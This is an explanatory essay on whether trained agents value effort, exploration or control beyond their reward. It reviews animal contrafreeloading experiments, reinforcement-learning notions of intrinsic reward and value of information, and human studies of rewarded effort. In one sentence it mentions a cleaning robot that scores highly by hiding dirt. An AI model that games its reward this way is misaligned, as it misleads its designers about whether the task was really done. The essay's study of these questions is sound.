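# Do trained agents value effort, exploration and control beyond their reward?

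## What it means to value something beyond reward

Many animals work for food they could get for free. A rat will press a lever for food pellets even when a dish of identical pellets sits beside it. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus reported in *Free food or earned food?* (1997) that animals of many species do it unless they are quite hungry. People sometimes pay for a choice that gains them nothing, or for information they cannot use. A similar question about artificial agents is whether a system trained for one stated objective also comes to value effort, exploration or control for their own sake.

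A rat that presses a lever for food when free food is available does not necessarily value the pressing. It may be checking whether the lever has become the better source of food, or pressing may have led to food so often that it has become attractive by association. In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, Neuringer (1969) found that both pigeons and rats worked for food beside free food, and concluded that producing food can be its own reward. But rats stop pressing once the lever stops producing food, according to *Contra-freeloading*, a post by Luck Lab, a research group at the University of California, Davis. So if the rat values anything beyond the food, it probably values getting food by its own action rather than just moving the lever. To show even that much, an experimenter would need to find that the rat still presses when it knows that pressing cannot bring more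 or better food, now or later.

### Agents, rewards and objectives

An agent is anything, such as an animal, robot or computer program, that observes its situation and acts in a way that affects the situation it faces next. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. At every step, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to bring in more reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the source of this number as a "critic", which scores what the agent did without showing the agent what it should have done.

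The algorithm is designed to increase the agent's expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the next three rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at r₃ adds 0.81 to the return.

Nobody can read such a number off an animal, so for animals and people "reward" means the food, money or other payoff that the experimenter controls. The two usages do not match exactly. Psychologists separate rewards, which are objects or events, from the reward signals that neurons produce, and Barto argues that the number in reinforcement learning corresponds to the signal. It remains unclear what that signal is in a person. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in us, if anything, corresponds to the reward function, the rule that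 assigns a reward to each situation. A rat that gives up pellets to press a lever has gone beyond the experimenter's reward, but it may still be following a signal in its own brain.

Something has instrumental value to an agent when it leads to more reward later, as a key to a food store does. It has terminal value when the agent values it apart from any reward it leads to. A drive is a stable tendency to keep pursuing something even when doing so no longer raises the reward, whether or not the agent has feelings.

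One objection to the idea of a value beyond reward comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which proposes that everything people mean by goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, quote this "reward hypothesis" and find its notion of a goal limiting. Taken loosely, the hypothesis would make the question empty, because for any behaviour one can invent a reward that the behaviour maximizes. For the rat, it would be a reward that includes a small amount for each press. Fixing the reward before looking at the behaviour avoids this problem, whether that reward is the one given in the experiment or the number that the engineers used in training.

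That remedy works less well for agents that set their own goals. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an agent that selects its own reward function, preferring goals whose pursuit it expects to turn out better than it had predicted. For such an agent, the fixed standard has to be the higher-order quantity it uses to choose goals.

### Two optimizers

A training objective is the quantity an optimizer uses to select among behaviours. For natural selection, that quantity is reproduction, and for a training algorithm, it is a score. Over many generations, natural selection also shaped the reward system that an animal uses to learn during its life.

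Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulation that separates the two objectives. A learning agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. Each meal added one unit of "fitness", the stand-in for reproductive success. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

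The researchers then searched 54,000 reward functions for the one under which agents ate most over a lifetime. The best one gave 0.5 or 0.3 for being fed, depending on the boxes, and −0.05 for most hungry moments, but only −0.01 for those when a box was half open. The boxes held no food during the first half of life, so opening them was the most rewarding thing an agent could do. The agents played with the boxes, learned the way to them, and were ready when food appeared. They ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating.

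Whether this play goes beyond the objective depends on which objective is meant. It added nothing to fitness at the time, though it increased fitness later. It was the best available action according to the agent's own reward. Singh and colleagues note that even sex is only a predictor of evolutionary success. If reproduction is the objective, nearly every animal motive is for something else, so a claim that an animal values effort beyond reward has to mean beyond food or some other reward within its lifetime.

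For an artificial agent, the relevant objective is the one used in training, which may differ from what the designer intended. A cleaning robot that gets a high score by hiding dirt is not doing what its designer wanted, but it has not gone beyond its reward. Language models are harder to judge because they are usually trained on more than one objective. They first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and are later rewarded for answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. A habit that earns no reward in the later stage may have helped the model predict text in the earlier one.

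### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, as when a pupil does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. The term goes back to a 1950 paper in which Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward.

In machine learning, "intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from. The extrinsic reward comes from the task, and the designer of the learning algorithm has to take it as given. The algorithm itself computes the intrinsic reward, for example from how new or surprising a situation is. Ady and colleagues note that psychologists use the word differently. The agent is usually trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards, r = αr_int + βr_ext. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still makes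 much the same distinction, tying extrinsic reward to the desired task and intrinsic reward to generally helpful behaviour such as exploration.

A motivation can be internal without being intrinsic. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of hunger, which arises inside the animal, yet an animal that looks for food because it is hungry is extrinsically motivated. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, sought a definition that would serve both fields and based it on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. As Aubret and colleagues summarize it, an activity is intrinsically motivating when its interest depends on how pieces of information compare with one another, regardless of what they mean. For example, a strange pattern attracts because it differs from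 earlier patterns. Singh and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In their view, a reward seems more intrinsic the less directly it is connected to evolutionary success.

The difference matters for interpreting the evidence. If a designer adds an exploration bonus, an extra reward for novelty, and the agent explores, it is intrinsically motivated in the machine-learning sense. It is still maximizing the reward it was trained to maximize, which includes the bonus, so its exploration goes beyond the task score but not beyond its total reward.

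### Four explanations of the same behaviour

When an agent keeps working, exploring or choosing where it seems to have nothing to gain, the simplest explanation is that it does gain something and the observer has missed it. Inglis and colleagues give this kind of explanation for contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even though free food is available. They argue that an animal works at the poorer food source to keep its estimate of that source up to date, since the source may unpredictably become the best place to feed. If they are right, the work is a means to food and there is no separate drive to explain.

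Another possibility is that evolution or a designer built the drive in. Singh and colleagues favour this explanation for curiosity in animals, partly because children begin to explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. The equivalent in an artificial agent is an exploration bonus, which one can check for by reading the code.

Learning can also attach value to whatever used to come before reward. In what psychologists call secondary reinforcement, a stimulus that has often preceded food comes to reinforce behaviour by itself. Reinforcement learning has a close parallel, in which the agent estimates how much reward tends to follow each situation and adjusts the estimate a little after every experience. If a lever's estimated value starts at 0, a pellet is worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.1 after the first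 pellet, to 0.19 after the second, and eventually close to 1. If the pellets then stop, the lever still attracts the agent for a while because the estimate falls gradually, to about 0.9 after one empty press, 0.81 after two, and 0.12 after twenty.

This fading offers a way to tell a learned value from a built-in drive. According to Singh and colleagues, a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless it is often paired again with the primary one, whereas the chance to explore keeps its power without such pairing. The method works only if the agent is still learning. Many artificial agents stop learning when training ends, so their learned values would not fade and would look just like built-in ones. The origin of a value can be hard to settle even in people. *Metacognition of curiosity*, a study of how well people predict their own curiosity, allows that either evolution or individual development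 may have produced the desire for useless information, because information is generally useful.

Imitation is a fourth possible explanation in language models. People write about enjoying a challenge, resenting pointless work and wanting to be free to decide. A model trained to predict such writing can express the same sentiments when asked what it prefers, so such statements alone are weak evidence of a drive. If the model kept acting on the preference even when doing so reduced its reward, it would have a drive by the definition above, with human text as its source.

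### A lever worth testing

The explanation that the behaviour still serves the reward makes numerical predictions. Suppose a free dish gives 10 pellets a day and a lever gives 5, unless the lever has permanently improved to 15, which has a probability of 0.2. The agent wants as many pellets as possible, can use only one source each day, and can learn the lever's state only by spending a day on it.

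On the day of the test, the agent can expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 pellets, 3 fewer than the dish would have given. If the lever has improved, the agent stays with it and gains 5 pellets over the dish on each later day. If not, it returns to the dish and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1 pellet for each later day. With n days left, counting the day of the test, there are n − 1 later days, so the expected net gain is (n − 1) − 3 = n − 4 pellets.

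| Days left | Pellets from the dish only | Expected pellets if the agent tests first | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 106 | +6 |

An agent that tests the lever with ten days left may only be maximizing food. An observer who sees only the first day would think it had passed up a full dish for a worse lever.

The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from learning something before making a decision. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces two ways of measuring it when attitudes to risk matter: the rise in expected utility, and the most that a decision-maker should pay to know. For an agent that only counts pellets, a report on the state of the lever before the first of ten days would be worth 10 pellets, one for each day. Testing the lever provides the same information but gains the agent less, because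 it has to rely on the lever for pellets during the test. On the last day, a report in advance would still be worth 1 pellet, but the test would be worth −3 because the answer would come too late to use. Theories that give information only this kind of value predict that a decision-maker will seek it only when the expected benefit exceeds what they must give up to get it. In an example from *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a clairvoyant who charges $100 for a stock forecast is worth visiting only if acting on the forecast should earn more than $100.

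An agent that knows it is the last day, knows the odds and still tests the lever therefore values something other than food. It must know both, because an agent that is wrong about either could test the lever purely for the food. If the agent puts the probability of an improved lever at p instead of 0.2, its expected net gain from testing with n days left is 5p(n + 1) − 5, which is positive whenever p is greater than 1/(n + 1). With ten days left, a probability of about 9 per cent is enough to justify the test. On the last day, the agent must think an improvement more likely than not. A last-day test by a well-informed agent does not show whether the drive was built in, learned or copied from people.

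It is easier to tell people than rats that a choice is their last, and the Horizon Task, which the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues developed, makes use of this. Participants choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts, after a few compulsory draws that can leave them knowing one machine better than the other. They then get either one free choice or six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that nothing participants learn can help them when they have a single choice left, whereas with six, trying the less familiar machine early may improve their later choices. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that participants do pick that machine more often when they have six choices, so some of their exploration depends on how useful it is. The single-choice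 games serve as a baseline, because people differ in how much they like or dislike ambiguity. Someone who favoured the less familiar machine even with only one choice would resemble the agent that tests the lever on its last day, though a taste for uncertain gambles could explain that choice as easily as a wish to learn.

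## Animals that work for food they could have free

The study of contrafreeloading began with an experiment on about 200 rats that Jensen published in 1963. The rats learned to press a bar for food, and Jensen varied how many rewarded presses they made before the test. Each rat then had one day when it could keep pressing or eat the same food from a dish. The rats kept pressing even though free food was available, and those that had made more rewarded presses before the test earned a larger share of their food. Jensen concluded that rats prefer pressing to "freeloading".

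Six years later, Neuringer reported similar behaviour in pigeons and rats. Some psychologists then began to write as if animals always preferred to earn their food. In 1972, Taylor objected in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon* that this confused the claim that animals will press for food they could have free with the claim that they prefer to. Jensen's rats had earned more than half of their food only after more than 640 rewarded presses.

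Taylor then gave 25 hungry rats a longer test. Each rat first earned 1,000 pellets by pressing a bar. After one day with only a dish of free pellets, it had 15 daily sessions of 20 minutes with both the bar and the dish. The rats slightly preferred the dish on the first day and preferred it more strongly as the days went on. Only three of the 25 preferred earned food. When Taylor repeated the experiment with water and 25 thirsty rats, none preferred to work, and by the end the group took about 95 per cent of its water from the free dish. Taylor suspected that Jensen's rats would have shifted towards free food too if their test had lasted longer than a day.

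In 1970 the psychologist Devendra Singh reported a result closer to Jensen's. Children preferred to press a bar for rewards they could have had without pressing. Singh's rats also preferred pressing for food to receiving it at the same rate without pressing. This test was gentler than Jensen's because the free food came no faster, so pressing took effort but no extra time. In a 1981 experiment by Tarte, adults also pressed a lever for sweets or money they could have had free, and younger participants were keener to do so than older ones.

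### Doing some work and preferring to work

In a 1977 review, Osborne counted an animal as preferring to work if it earned at least half of its food. Others count any work at all, because under optimal foraging theory animals gain as much energy as they can for the least effort, and so should do no work while free food lasts. Even a small share of earned food therefore needs explaining, but only a share above half suggests that the animal would rather work.

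Whether an animal counts as choosing to work for food can depend on the definition used. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, tested 17 pet cats at home over about ten meals each. Half of the food was in an open tray and half was in a puzzle, from which the cats had to scoop it with a paw. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, so none preferred to work. But five cats took their first bite from the puzzle at least once, nine got more than a tenth of their food from it, and 15 ate at least some food from it.

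Even the cats that got the largest share of their food from the puzzle may not have liked working for it. The four cats that did the most work also ate most of the food on offer, and an animal that empties both feeders gets half its food from each, whichever it prefers. One cat started with the puzzle at only two meals in ten, even though it ate 77.5 grams from each feeder.

Dogs are much like cats in this respect. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, offered 38 dogs a tray and a "snuffle mat", a mat of fabric strips with food hidden among them. They recorded which one each dog approached first at each of ten meals. Thirty dogs went to the mat first at least once, but only one did so often enough to count as preferring it. The researchers also sorted earlier experiments by whether they had shown a preference or only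 a willingness to work. They found that the pigeon studies, including Neuringer's, had not assessed preference, and that results conflicted for rats, pigs and domestic chickens.

Birds other than pigeons often come close to the halfway mark:

- van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij (2023), in *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, gave 21 grey parrots two bowls of pellets and two pipes with holes from which they could pick the same pellets. Eleven of the birds were healthy and ten damaged their own feathers.
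- Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, let eight kea, playful parrots from New Zealand, choose between a cup with a lid and a cup without one. They compared the kea with four grey parrots from an earlier experiment.
- Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, offered 12 budgerigars food in the open, under wood shavings, or under shavings and plastic wrap, two containers at a time.
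- Bessa Ferreira, Simoni and colleagues (2021), in *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*, taught chickens bred for meat that one chamber had mealworms on a bare floor and another had them mixed into litter. They then emptied both chambers and timed how long each bird spent in them.

| Animals | Measure | Result for the harder option |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy grey parrots, pipes or bowls | Share of food eaten | 39% on average |
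| Grey parrots, cups with the same food | Choices of the lidded cup | 87% for one bird, 26–36% for three |
| Kea, cups with the same food | Choices of the lidded cup | 39–50% |
| Budgerigars that were not hungry | First choices | 31 of 56 |
| Chickens that often went outdoors | Time in the litter chamber | 55% |
| Chickens that seldom went outdoors | Time in the litter chamber | 47% |
| Pet dogs | First approaches | 26% on average |

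A kea that takes the lidded cup about half the time acts as though the lid makes no difference. Smith and colleagues also tested how much food a kea would give up to open a lid. When the lidded cup held something the bird liked less than the free food, no kea chose it in more than 6 of 36 trials. So if kea enjoy opening lids, they usually value it less than the difference between, say, a hazelnut and a sultana.

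The budgerigars varied widely around their average. Six spent between 62 and 98 per cent of their time at the harder container, while one spent none. Time at a container is a poor measure of food eaten, because untrained budgerigars failed to reach the food in 27 of the 37 trials in which they tried the container with the plastic wrap. Also, in some of the 56 choices, both containers required work.

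### Hunger, effort and upbringing

According to Rothkoff and colleagues, Inglis and colleagues concluded in a 1997 review that animals work less for food they could have free when they are hungry or the work is hard. They work more when they have practised the task or grown up with little to see and do.

Hunger has the most consistent effect. In a 1986 experiment by Inglis and Ferguson, starlings searched less for hidden food the longer they had gone without eating, though even after eight hours they got a quarter of their food that way. Van Zeeland's parrots mostly ate from the bowls in the first hour after feeding and turned to the pipes later. Taylor's rats, which had gone 23 hours without food, became more likely to press as each session went on. This pattern does not favour any one explanation, because a hungry animal has reason to put off exploration, play and amusement.

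The budgerigars chose open food first more often when the alternative was harder to reach. Between open food and food under shavings, they split their first choices almost evenly, 30 to 32. When the container with shavings also had plastic wrap, they chose the open food first 41 times and the covered food 24 times. Van Zeeland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which orange-winged Amazon parrots opened wooden cubes to get oversized pellets but would not do so for ordinary ones.

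The evidence on housing is less consistent. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, kept eight young rats in either bare or enriched surroundings for 39 days, then moved them to chambers with both free and earned food. Over the following weeks, only the rats from bare surroundings preferred to press for their food. But the grey parrots with feather damage, which researchers link to a lack of chances to forage, worked less than healthy birds, getting 21 per cent of their food from the pipes compared with 39 per cent for the healthy birds. Van Zeeland and colleagues suggest that long exposure to poor conditions may alter the brain in ways that weaken the motivation to forage.

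Breeding also seems to matter. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, work more for food than laying hens do, and laying hens work more than chickens bred for meat. One explanation is that birds bred to put their energy into eggs or growth have less to spare for searching.

### Hidden food and visible food

If animals work in order to learn about a food source, as Inglis and colleagues propose, they should stop when they can learn the same thing by looking. Forkman (1996), in *The foraging behaviour of Mongolian gerbils*, tested this in four experiments. When the gerbils could see all the food, they preferred the easier source, choosing seeds without husks over seeds with husks and seeds in a bowl over seeds glued to a stick. When the food in the harder source was hidden, they preferred that source, looking for seeds under lids although there were seeds in a bowl, and on a camouflaging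 surface although they could see seeds on a plain one.

The gerbils' tasks differed in the action required as well as in visibility, because one involved taking off a husk and the other lifting a lid. In *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999) kept the action nearly constant. Eight starlings had a dish of free turkey crumbs and a second dish with 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand. A plastic membrane covered the second dish, and the birds could pierce it equally easily whether it was clear or opaque. In training, they ate the same amount through both kinds. A separate test showed that they could not smell whether a dish contained food.

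The starlings ate more from the free dish when the cover was clear, and more from the sand when it was opaque. Bean and colleagues concluded that the work could not be its own reward, because the birds would then have worked about equally under both covers. The result is evidence against a liking for effort itself, but weaker evidence against a liking for searching, because a starling that can see the crumbs has little to search for.

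### Fear, habit and change

The hidden-food experiments also bear on several older explanations, including fear of the unfamiliar dish. A rat that has pressed a bar for days may avoid a dish that suddenly appears beside it, and so seem to prefer pressing. Taylor's rats partly fit this explanation, because they took more from the dish as they got used to it. But fear cannot explain why the grey parrots ate from their bowls first and then worked at the pipes.

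Habit from training has better support. A bar that has often brought food becomes attractive by association, which would explain why Jensen's rats pressed more the more practice they had. Trained budgerigars also spent more time than untrained ones at the hardest container when the alternative was the moderately hard one. Yet most of Taylor's rats still preferred the dish after 1,000 rewarded presses, compared with Jensen's 640. They also used the bar less and less, even though every press still brought a pellet, which should have maintained the value the bar had gained in training. Habit also doesn't explain the starlings' behaviour, because they had practised equally with clear and opaque covers.

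Another possible explanation is that animals enjoy changes in what they see and hear, which pressing a bar produces and taking food from a dish does not. This fits Coburn and Tarte's results for rats raised in bare surroundings with little stimulation. It fits less well with the grey parrots, which used the same pipes at a steady rate for four weeks, long after the novelty should have worn off.

Van Zeeland and colleagues take that persistence as evidence of a behavioural need, a strong internal motivation to perform behaviour typical of the species, such as foraging. Convenience may explain part of it. Most of the birds preferred the upper bowl and the upper pipe, which were close to where they rested, and the favourite bowl was often nearly empty by the end of the day. A parrot that had emptied the upper bowl may have found it easier to use the nearby pipe than to go down to the other bowl.

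A need to forage also does not explain why gerbils, which eat seeds, chose seeds without husks. Pigs prefer a chamber with straw and hidden food to one with only straw, so rooting alone is apparently not enough for them. Bessa Ferreira and colleagues propose testing the need to forage more directly, by giving chickens a choice between an empty chamber and one with litter but no food.

Some parrots have come close to passing such a test. Three of the four grey parrots and two of the eight kea preferred cups with lids even when both cups were empty. In 18 trials, a kea named Bruce opened a lid to get the same food he could have had free, and in 13 of them he left the food uneaten. Given a choice between an empty cup with a lid and an open cup containing his least favourite food, he chose the empty cup two times out of three. Smith and colleagues suggest that animals work for free food partly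 because the task is play to them. Their comparison of the two species gives this mixed support. Kea play more than grey parrots and were generally more willing to open lids, but none of them preferred walnuts in the shell, while two of five greys did.

### What the starlings had learned

If animals work for food in order to learn, those that work more should know more. Bean and colleagues tested this with 12 other starlings. For three days, the birds could feed from four dishes with differently coloured rims: one full of crumbs, one a quarter crumbs, one with even fewer, and one with only sand. On the fourth day, the researchers removed the full dish and filled the other three with sand, so that only the colours could guide the birds. The starlings reliably went first to the dish that had been second best, so they had learned where to look for food when the best dish was gone.

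But starlings that had worked little chose about as well as starlings that had worked a lot, even though the average share of food they earned ranged from none to all. Birds that worked less because the researchers had kept them hungry beforehand also showed no clear loss of knowledge. With 12 birds and one recorded choice per test, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Still, it suggests that the birds learned most of what they needed from a few pecks and little from much of their later work.

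Varying uncertainty is a weak test of the information account, because the account can fit opposite results. In a 1991 experiment, Forkman varied how much the quality of a food source changed between sessions, and gerbils worked less when it changed a lot. The explanation was that information about such a source soon goes out of date. Bean and colleagues point out that the account could equally have explained the reverse, because animals have nothing new to learn from a source that never changes.

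A simple model shows why more uncertainty can either raise or lower the value of checking a patch. Suppose that a patch is either full or empty and switches overnight with probability s, which is at most one half. An animal that checks the patch today will guess tomorrow's state correctly with probability 1 − s. An animal that last checked yesterday will be right with probability (1 − s)² + s², since the patch may have switched twice. Today's check therefore improves the guess by s − 2s². This improvement is zero for a patch that never changes, rises to 12.5 percentage points when s is 0.25, and falls back to zero when s is 0.5, because today's state then gives no information about tomorrow's. Only an experiment that covers several rates of change could show whether animals follow this curve.

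The information account is also compatible with a drive. Even if sampling poorer food sources helps animals in the wild, natural selection could have produced this behavior either by making them weigh up what they might learn or by making them like to search even when there is nothing left to learn. The second possibility better fits the starlings that worked hard but knew no more than the others, and the parrots that used the pipes for a month. The parrots' two bowls held a total of 120 grams of pellets a day, and the birds ate about 68 grams in all, so they never needed the pipes. But a parrot cannot know that someone will refill the bowls tomorrow, and if nobody did, it would be sensible to keep up with a second source of food.

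## When effort itself becomes attractive

The more often Jensen's rats had earned food by pressing a bar, the more they kept pressing it when a full dish of food was beside them. One explanation is that reward changes how much an animal likes the work itself. A history of reward could then give an animal or a person a drive that was not there at the start. This idea conflicts with the well-supported finding in psychology that effort makes an action less attractive.

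Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work when both arms lead to the same food. People avoid mentally demanding tasks even when easier ones take just as long and produce as many errors. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* reviews this evidence and reports that some people will even endure physical pain to avoid mental effort. Kukkonen et al. (2025) call the unpleasantness of mental effort one of the more robust findings about human behaviour, citing a 2024 meta-analysis.

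Some people choose effort when they don't have to. Most participants in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some occasionally picked the harder one, especially when they could earn more. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Participants gave reasons that don't require liking effort: the sorting was interesting, they did not want to sit idle until the next round, or they wanted to stay in practice.

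### Valuing the work or valuing what it brings

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that people find effort burdensome but also value it. They will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. They give more to a charity when the fundraising event is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic, though they are less willing to join a strenuous fundraiser when they can see an effortless one for the same cause. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard.

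In most of the evidence that Inzlicht and colleagues reviewed, effort raised the value of its product, such as the furniture. There was less evidence that people value the effort itself. Their model of the difference fits on one line if everything grows in proportion to effort:

V = pR(1 + we) + (b − c)e

Here V is the value of taking on a task that needs e units of effort and offers a prize worth R with probability p. Each unit of effort subtracts c from V. The effort can also add to V in two ways: w measures how much it increases the value of the prize, and b measures how rewarding each unit is in itself. In the ordinary view of effort, both w and b are zero.

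Suppose an easy task takes 1 unit of effort and a hard task takes 3. Each unit subtracts 1 from the payoff, and both tasks always earn the same prize.

| What effort does | Prize of 10: easy, hard | No prize: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only costs (w = 0, b = 0) | 9, 7 | −1, −3 |
| Sweetens the prize (w = 0.2, b = 0) | 11, 13 | −1, −3 |
| Is rewarding in itself (w = 0, b = 1.5) | 10.5, 11.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |

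A person who enjoys earned prizes and a person who enjoys effort both choose the hard task when there is a prize, but only the person who enjoys effort still chooses it when there is none. Representing the relationship between effort and value with straight lines is a simplification, since Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) note that earlier research linked the two by curves of several shapes. Whatever the shape, letting people choose a task's difficulty without a prize is still a useful way to tell the two kinds of people apart, provided that they believe there is no prize.

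### Learned industriousness

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed in 1992 that reward can make effort attractive, a process he called learned industriousness. Outside the laboratory, larger rewards usually take more work, so an animal often feels effort shortly before it gets one. *Training Willpower* explains that the feeling of effort then leads the animal to expect a large reward. Effort becomes a secondary reinforcer, much as a lever does when it keeps producing pellets. Different kinds of hard tasks produce this same feeling, so an animal that has learned to value it in one task should also work harder at others.

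Eisenberger and others tested this last step by rewarding effort in one task and measuring persistence in another. Rats that had to press a lever hard for food later kept going longer on a runway than rats that had only needed to press lightly. Students and older children rewarded for demanding mental tasks later worked harder at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy mental tasks.

These results show that persistence carries over, but they don't explain why. Experimenters can't tell a rat on a runway that its effort will go unrewarded, so the rat may have learned that persisting leads to food. In the model, this would mean that its estimate of p has risen, and b could still be zero.

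In a small experiment with pigeons, the learned preference for more work was reversible. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* reports that, before any special training, none of the birds ended up preferring a key that needed more pecks, although two gave it up only after the researchers raised the number of pecks required. After one history of work and reward, those two birds chose the key that needed more pecks much more often. The preference shrank again when the researchers changed that history, which fits a learned value better than a lasting preference for pecking.

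### Paying people for effort

People, unlike rats, can be certain that payment has ended. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues used this in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022). In their laboratory experiment, 121 people first did 15 rounds of a memory task, pressing a key whenever a letter matched the letter shown one, two or three places earlier. After each round they received between 1 and 60 cents. One group's pay rose with effort, which the researchers inferred from how forcefully each person's heart contracted. The other group's pay was random. Neither group knew what determined the amount.

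Everyone then solved 50 addition problems and could choose among five levels of difficulty. The researchers told them they would receive no pay or feedback and that nobody could see their answers. Those who had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, against 2.87 for the others. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation. It was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but became significant when the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029).

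Five online experiments with 1,457 people used a simpler rule, in which one group's pay depended only on the difficulty of each round. Two of the experiments found a significant effect individually. Across all five, the pooled difference between the groups was 0.22 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). With an effect of that size, someone who had been paid more for harder rounds would choose a higher difficulty level than someone from the other group about 56 per cent of the time.

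The effect is small compared with the effort people volunteered anyway. In the laboratory, people whose pay had been random still chose a level close to 3, even though they could have spent the session adding numbers from 1 to 3. Boredom may explain much of this. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people sometimes seek effort to escape a task that is too easy.

It is also unclear what the paid group had learned. In the laboratory, the hardest rounds paid 40 to 60 cents and the easiest 1 to 5, so pay depended mostly on difficulty and less on effort. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept choosing hard problems out of something like habit, even though they no longer expected pay. The gap stayed steady over the unpaid problems in the laboratory and, if anything, widened online, whereas a habit might be expected to fade. However, the unpaid phase lasted only about 20 minutes.

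In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) paid for effort more directly. Their 194 participants did a similar memory task. One group received a cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which a phase of the heartbeat shortened, a sign of effort, regardless of how hard the round was. Each person in the other group received the same amounts as someone in the first, but in shuffled order. Both groups then solved easy and hard addition problems without pay, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

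After hard problems, people who had been paid for effort showed more activity in the smiling muscle than the other group. The groups did not differ on this measure before or during the problems, or in frowning muscle activity at any point. They also did not differ in their ratings of how much they wanted to do the problems or liked doing them. The researchers had predicted differences in these ratings too, so the muscle result is fairly isolated support for the idea that effort had become pleasant. The researchers also assigned the problems, so the experiment could not show whether people would choose harder ones.

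Lin and colleagues ran another test in 2024, comparing pay for effort with pay for performance. This is stricter than a comparison with random pay, because both groups can earn more by trying. According to Kraus and colleagues, an experiment that made this comparison found results similar to Clay's but weaker.

Practice at hard work does not seem to be enough to make effort attractive. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* found no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, in their brains' response to it, or in how much effort they volunteered on another task. The training group reported valuing effort more, but the difference was unrelated to the training. These results do not contradict Eisenberger's theory, which requires effort to lead to reward, because the training mainly gave students more exposure to effort.

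In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people whose task was split into parts, with rewards, enjoyed putting effort into it more than a control group did (an average rating of 5.39 against 4.67). They did not report working harder. Because the treatment included rewards, the ratings do not show that the enjoyment would last without them.

If reward can make effort attractive, why do people so often avoid it? Clay and colleagues suggest that everyday life usually rewards success instead of effort. People fail more often at hard tasks, so they may learn to associate effort with failure. In their memory task, participants did put more effort into harder rounds and perform worse on them. The explanation is plausible, but unless researchers know what a person's past efforts led to, the theory can fit either a liking for effort or a dislike of it.

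### Relief after hard work

Effort can also make a reward seem better because the effort is unpleasant. In 2000, Clement and colleagues trained pigeons to peck a key either once or 20 times before a pair of coloured lights appeared. Pecking the right colour brought the same food in either case. When the researchers later offered the two rewarded colours side by side, the birds chose the colour from the 20-peck trials about two-thirds of the time.

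According to the explanation known as within-trial contrast, the bird values a signal by how much it improves the bird's state. Suppose one peck lowers that state from 0 to −1, 20 pecks lower it to −5, and the food signal then raises it to 10. The signal brings a rise of 11 after one peck and 15 after 20, so the colour shown after 20 pecks seems better. The larger rise only makes up for the larger drop, so the bird has no reason to seek out the extra pecking. Contrast can therefore make an animal prefer things that took more effort to get, even if it dislikes effort throughout.

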